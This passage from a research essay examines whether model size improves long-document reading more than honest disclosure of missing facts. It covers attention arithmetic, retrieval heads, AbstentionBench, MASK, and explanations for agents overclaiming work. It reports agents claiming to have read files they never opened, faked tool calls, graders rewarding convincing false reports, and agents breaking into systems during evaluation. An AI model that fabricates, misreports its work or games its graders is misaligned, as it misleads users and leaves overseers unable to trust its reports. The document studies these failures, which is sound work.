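where L is the log-odds of the behaviour, t is training time, k is a constant for the training set-up, and g is how much better those responses score than the alternatives. At the start of training, π(1 − π) is 0.0099 for a model that abstains 1% of the time and 0.21 for one that abstains 30% of the time, so abstention would initially grow about 21 times as fast in the second model. Two models of the same size could therefore respond very differently to the same rewards. Beam comes in only one size, so its results can't show whether larger models benefit more from this kind of training.

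According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including some with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI then tested the model on questions about charts after removing the images. GPT-5 gave confident answers 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the older o3.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model, so size may account for some of the improvement, but the training targeted this kind of failure. Even after that training, GPT-5 failed to report the broken file-reading tool in most of Guo and colleagues' tasks.

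## Why might size improve reading more than disclosure?

Reading and disclosure may come from different stages of training. A model seems to acquire much of its ability to find facts during pretraining, where extra parameters can help, while post-training has more influence on whether it reports that a fact is missing. The evidence only partly supports this explanation. Researchers have tested few of the proposed causes on models of different sizes, and in one pair of models from the same family, the larger model's advantage was greater at abstaining than at answering.

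The two abilities are also partly related, although Roig calls them distinct capabilities. Across his 35 models at 32K tokens, those that found more facts generally fabricated less (a rank correlation of about 0.80, calculated from his published rates). The link is much weaker among the twelve models that found more than 94% of the facts, whose fabrication rates ranged from 1.88% to 28.67%.

### Finding one token among many

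A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. Each of its layers contains many attention heads, and larger models usually have more of them. Before the model writes a token, each head scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens.

Suppose the token that gives Harlow Freight's notice period scores 10 points above each of n other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

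e^10 / (e^10 + n)

Since e^10 is about 22,000, the weight is 0.41 when n is 32,000, 0.15 when it is 128,000 and 0.10 when it is 200,000. The head's score advantage for the notice period is the same in each case, but the weight is spread over more text, an effect known as attention dilution. To keep the weight at 0.41 as n grows from 32,000 to 128,000, the score advantage must increase by ln 4, or about 1.39.

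A modest improvement in matching can offset a large increase in length. If extra parameters raised an attention head's advantage from 10 to 11.39, the larger model would read 128K tokens as well as the smaller one reads 32K.

Real distractors vary in relevance, though. Roig's 2025 test had 10 leases at 32K and 60 at 200K. Suppose the rent in every other lease scores only 2 points below the right one. At 32K, the right rent gets 27% of the weight and the nine wrong ones share 33%. At 200K, the right rent gets 6% and the 59 wrong ones share 44%. A model with these weights could easily take a figure from another lease.

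If the right rent is missing, the weights still add up to 1, and the 59 wrong rents share 47% of the total. A head can learn to put its weight on an uninformative token when nothing matches, and later layers can learn to treat this as a sign that the fact is missing. But finding a fact that is present requires neither step, so a model could become much better at matching without becoming better at noticing that nothing matches.

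These scores are invented, and a real model combines many heads over many layers. The arithmetic shows why length can hurt, but not by how much. Models can overcome dilution, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered all the single-fact questions correctly at 1 million tokens.

### Heads that copy from the text

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) looked for the heads that do this work in real models. It used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for it. A head copies a token if the model writes that token while the head is giving it more weight than any other. The head's retrieval score is

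needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

averaged over many tests. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 12-token needle scores 0.75 on that test. The heads with the highest scores are the retrieval heads.

Further training seems to leave these heads in place. Llama 2 7B used the same retrieval heads after extra training on long documents. Chat versions of Qwen models and mixture-of-experts models built from dense ones also used the same heads as the models they came from. This is some of the best evidence that reading depends on mechanisms formed in pretraining. It doesn't show that the heads work equally well after further training, and Liu and colleagues sharply reduced reading errors by training on small details.

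Disabling retrieval heads appears to reduce factual accuracy. Some methods save memory by discarding part of what the model has stored about earlier text, and *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* attributes the factual errors of certain such methods to their removal of retrieval heads. A model that can't retrieve the Harlow clause has to answer from other information.

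However, *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. If the contract said "two months" and the model answered "60 days", the score might not count the head that found the clause. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still starts from the same score to try to improve long-context performance by optimizing retrieval heads.

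The text in a needle test always contains the answer, so retrieval heads help explain how a model finds a notice period but not how it recognizes that there is no fee to find. The evidence that training preserves these heads comes from comparing versions of the same model, rather than models of different sizes in the same family, so it doesn't show whether larger models have better retrieval heads.

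### Filling a gap from memory

Pretraining teaches a model what text usually comes next. After "the termination fee is", contracts nearly always give an amount, so an amount is a likely continuation even when the supplied contract doesn't state one.

OpenAI's researchers and a co-author at Georgia Tech showed mathematically that this kind of error would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. They compared writing a true statement with a seemingly easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. For a model fresh from pretraining, the relationship is roughly

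error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

where half of the statements to judge are valid and half are random errors. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This minimum depends on the training text, not on the number of parameters. A larger model may remember more of what it has seen, but it can't remember a fee that no document contains. It may know more about typical haulage fees, which would make its inventions more believable. Deng's programming experiment hints at this, because the strongest model wrote more of the false successes that passed the system's checks.

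Another hypothetical example shows how a model can read better but fabricate just as often. Suppose a model chooses among three replies, each with probability proportional to e raised to its score.

| Invented model | Score of the fact in the text | Score of a familiar guess | Score of "not stated" | Correct when the fact is present | Invents when it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 3 | 2 | 94% | 73% |
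| Large | 8 | 4 | 3 | 98% | 73% |

When the fact is missing, the rate of invention depends only on the gap between the scores for the guess and "not stated", and size hasn't changed that gap. If the large model's score for "not stated" had remained at 2, it would have invented an answer 88% of the time. Raising that score to 6 would cut invention to 12%, but the model would answer only 87% of the answerable questions correctly.

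Research shows that when a model's memory conflicts with the supplied text, the model may follow either one. Sethi and colleagues cite ClashEval, which found that altered documents can override a model's correct knowledge, and FaithEval, which found that models gave unsupported answers when the documents contained no evidence. These findings don't establish that model size has an effect.

Two tests of tool use, one by Soni and one by Yang and colleagues, compare models of different sizes from the same family. Their results suggest that greater knowledge did not make larger models more likely to reject correct tool results or accept false ones. But the tools in these tests always supplied an answer, whereas the Harlow contract does not.

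To test the memory explanation, researchers could remove the fees from two sets of contracts, one from a real trade and one from a fictional trade with no customary fees. They would give both sets to sibling models and check whether each invented fee appears in another contract in the set. If models invent fees from memory, they should invent fewer for the fictional trade. If larger models invent more because they know more, their number of invented fees should also drop more.

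### When a guess is worth more than an admission

A model may detect that information is missing and still answer, because ordinary scoring gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, which rewards guessing. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t.

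For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, although the paper prints 2. A model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected score of

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so it should say "I don't know" and score zero. Under ordinary scoring, the same answer has an expected score of 0.6, and the model should give it.

Only one of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined could give any credit for abstaining. Access to documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because if a search fails to find the answer, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting the failure.

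The argument isn't directly about size, but it suggests a way that size could make fabrication worse. Suppose a small model's guesses are right 20% of the time and a large model's 40%. Under ordinary scoring, the large model gains twice as much from guessing, so training on such scores could push it harder towards answering. That habit, learned on answerable questions, could carry over to the question about Harlow's fee, where no guess could be right. This is only a prediction, and the results for the best-matched sibling models in the next test contradict it.

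### Does abstention improve with size?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that call for abstention. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without stating the dog's weight. Others have false premises or answers that nobody knows. It measured abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Asking for the dog's weight counts as abstaining, as does a sufficiently clear caveat.

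The paper concluded that size has almost no effect. Meta's standard versions of Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 66% at 8B, 64% at 70B and 68% at 405B. But the paper's results for Tülu 3, a series of openly released models built on Llama 3.1, are very different. Each cell gives the figure for the 8B model, then the 70B.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
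|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44%, 49% | 42%, 50% |
| Meta's post-training | 66%, 64% | 70%, 74% |
| Tülu 3 after training on example answers | 43%, 57% | 65%, 70% |
| Tülu 3 after training on preferred answers | 53%, 67% | 74%, 79% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 51%, 66% | 75%, 79% |

At every stage of Tülu 3, the 70B's abstention rate was 14 or 15 percentage points higher than the 8B's, while its accuracy was only 4 or 5 points higher. Size therefore helped disclosure more than answering. Meta's post-training raised the 8B's recall by 22 points and the 70B's by 15, which removed the larger model's small lead. The paper's claim about size describes Meta's finished models well, but it isn't a general rule.

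Training a model to reason had a larger effect than size, but it made models abstain less often. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions, compared with 46% for a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71% and its reasoning version, s1.1, on 43%. Both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions, but when a question lacked some information, they often invented it.

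Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers biases reasoning models towards definite ones. The test itself may also have contributed, because the researchers made the model stop after a fixed amount of reasoning and added the words "Final Answer" before its reply. Like CrewAI's prompt, that wording could encourage the model to give an answer when "I don't know" would be better.

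The results are least encouraging for missing details, the category closest to a contract that doesn't state a fee. The first two stages of Tülu 3's post-training tended to improve abstention overall, but the first stage sharply reduced it when the supplied context was incomplete. The researchers think the training data may have contained too few examples with incomplete context.

*AbstentionBench* has other limits as evidence about long documents. Most of its questions are short, and the models it tested date from early 2025 or before. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether a model had abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

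### Knowing without saying

Some models seem to detect problems that they don't report. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the two reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

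Size may improve a model's ability to detect a likely error more than its tendency to report one. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work by Kadavath and others in which models estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With the right prompt, these estimates became better calibrated as models grew, so answers rated 70% likely to be correct were correct closer to 70% of the time. Post-training can undo some of this improvement. OpenAI's researchers reproduce data showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

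The status line that nearly eliminated dishonest answers after tool failures supports the same explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently recognize most of the unusable results once its prompt gave it a way to report them. Developers often leave out instructions for tool failures. Sethi and colleagues found none in the standard prompts of nine toolkits for building agents.

If detection improves with size and reporting doesn't, a status line should help larger models more. Running the same prompt on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with a mix of failed and successful tool calls, would test this.

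### What MASK adds about honesty

On the MASK benchmark, honesty correlates negatively with training computation, which seems to show that larger models are less honest. Part of this correlation may come from how Ren and colleagues calculate the honesty score, which is the share of all cases in which a model does not lie. A case can't count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief about the fact.

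A model lies only when it contradicts something it believes, so a model that knows little has fewer chances to lie. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of cases and a large one in 90%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure. The small model lies in 25% of cases and the large one in 45%, so their honesty scores are 75% and 55%, even though both contradict their beliefs at the same rate. Dividing the number of lies by the number of cases with a consistent belief would remove this distortion.

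Size also can't explain some large differences between models in the published lie rates. Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28.0% of cases and the larger DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the same size as V3, lied in 42.9%. Ren and colleagues infer that high honesty scores probably reflect design decisions and fine-tuning rather than general capability, which fits these comparisons. Their automated scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases.

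One of MASK's six kinds of pressure is closer to document work than the others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in these cases the prompt privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to give the user a false account. Because the facts are in the context, the tester doesn't need to establish what the model believes. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family on these cases alone would show whether larger models more often contradict text in their context.

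Even then, MASK would miss much of what goes wrong in file reviews, because it counts explicit falsehoods but not omissions. It would not count an agent as lying if the agent skipped 85 files and didn't mention it.

### Two explanations for overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for why agents claim to have read files they never opened. In both, training fails to distinguish doing the work from saying it was done, but for different reasons.

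The first possible explanation is specification gaming, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A grader that sees only the final report can't reliably tell a complete review from a false but convincing claim of one. Suppose it gives 1 point to a review that looks complete, 0.4 to an honest partial review and 0 to a false claim that it detects. Overclaiming then has a higher expected score than honesty unless the grader catches at least 60% of false claims.

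OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. This evidence supports the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the same rewards caused the overclaiming in Smyth and colleagues' test.

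The second explanation is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. If an agent's training tasks were easy enough that it always finished them, its reports of finished work were always true. It could have learned either to finish the work or merely to report it finished, and it would have behaved the same way in training. The difference would appear only on a tedious job, such as reading 240 proofs.

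Neither explanation gives much reason to expect better disclosure from a larger model. A more capable model might write more convincing reports, which would make false claims harder for a grader to catch. It might also finish more of its training tasks, and so have fewer chances to learn to report an incomplete job honestly. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either cause.

A training experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train identical copies of a model, varying the difficulty of the tasks and what the grader can see. They would then test each copy on long reviews that it often leaves incomplete.

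| Training tasks | What the grader checks | If gaming is the cause | If misgeneralization is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes all of them | Final report only | Few overclaims | Many overclaims |
| The agent finishes all of them | Report and log of actions | Few overclaims | Many overclaims |
| The agent leaves some unfinished | Final report only | Many overclaims | Many overclaims |
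| The agent leaves some unfinished | Report and log of actions | Few overclaims | Few overclaims |

The first two rows are the real test because an agent that finishes every training task is never rewarded for a false claim, so it has no reason to overclaim later through gaming. If it still overclaims, it must have learned the wrong goal or brought the habit from earlier training. Researchers could check for an existing habit by testing the model before the experiment.

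The log would have to be secure. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records. An investigation by the evaluation organization METR, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A grader that relied on such a log could reward more elaborate false claims.

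To measure the effect of size, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a small and a large model from the same family. They would also have to give the larger model harder training tasks, so that both models left the same share of tasks unfinished. Otherwise the larger model would have fewer chances to learn to disclose gaps, and a difference in training would look like an effect of size.
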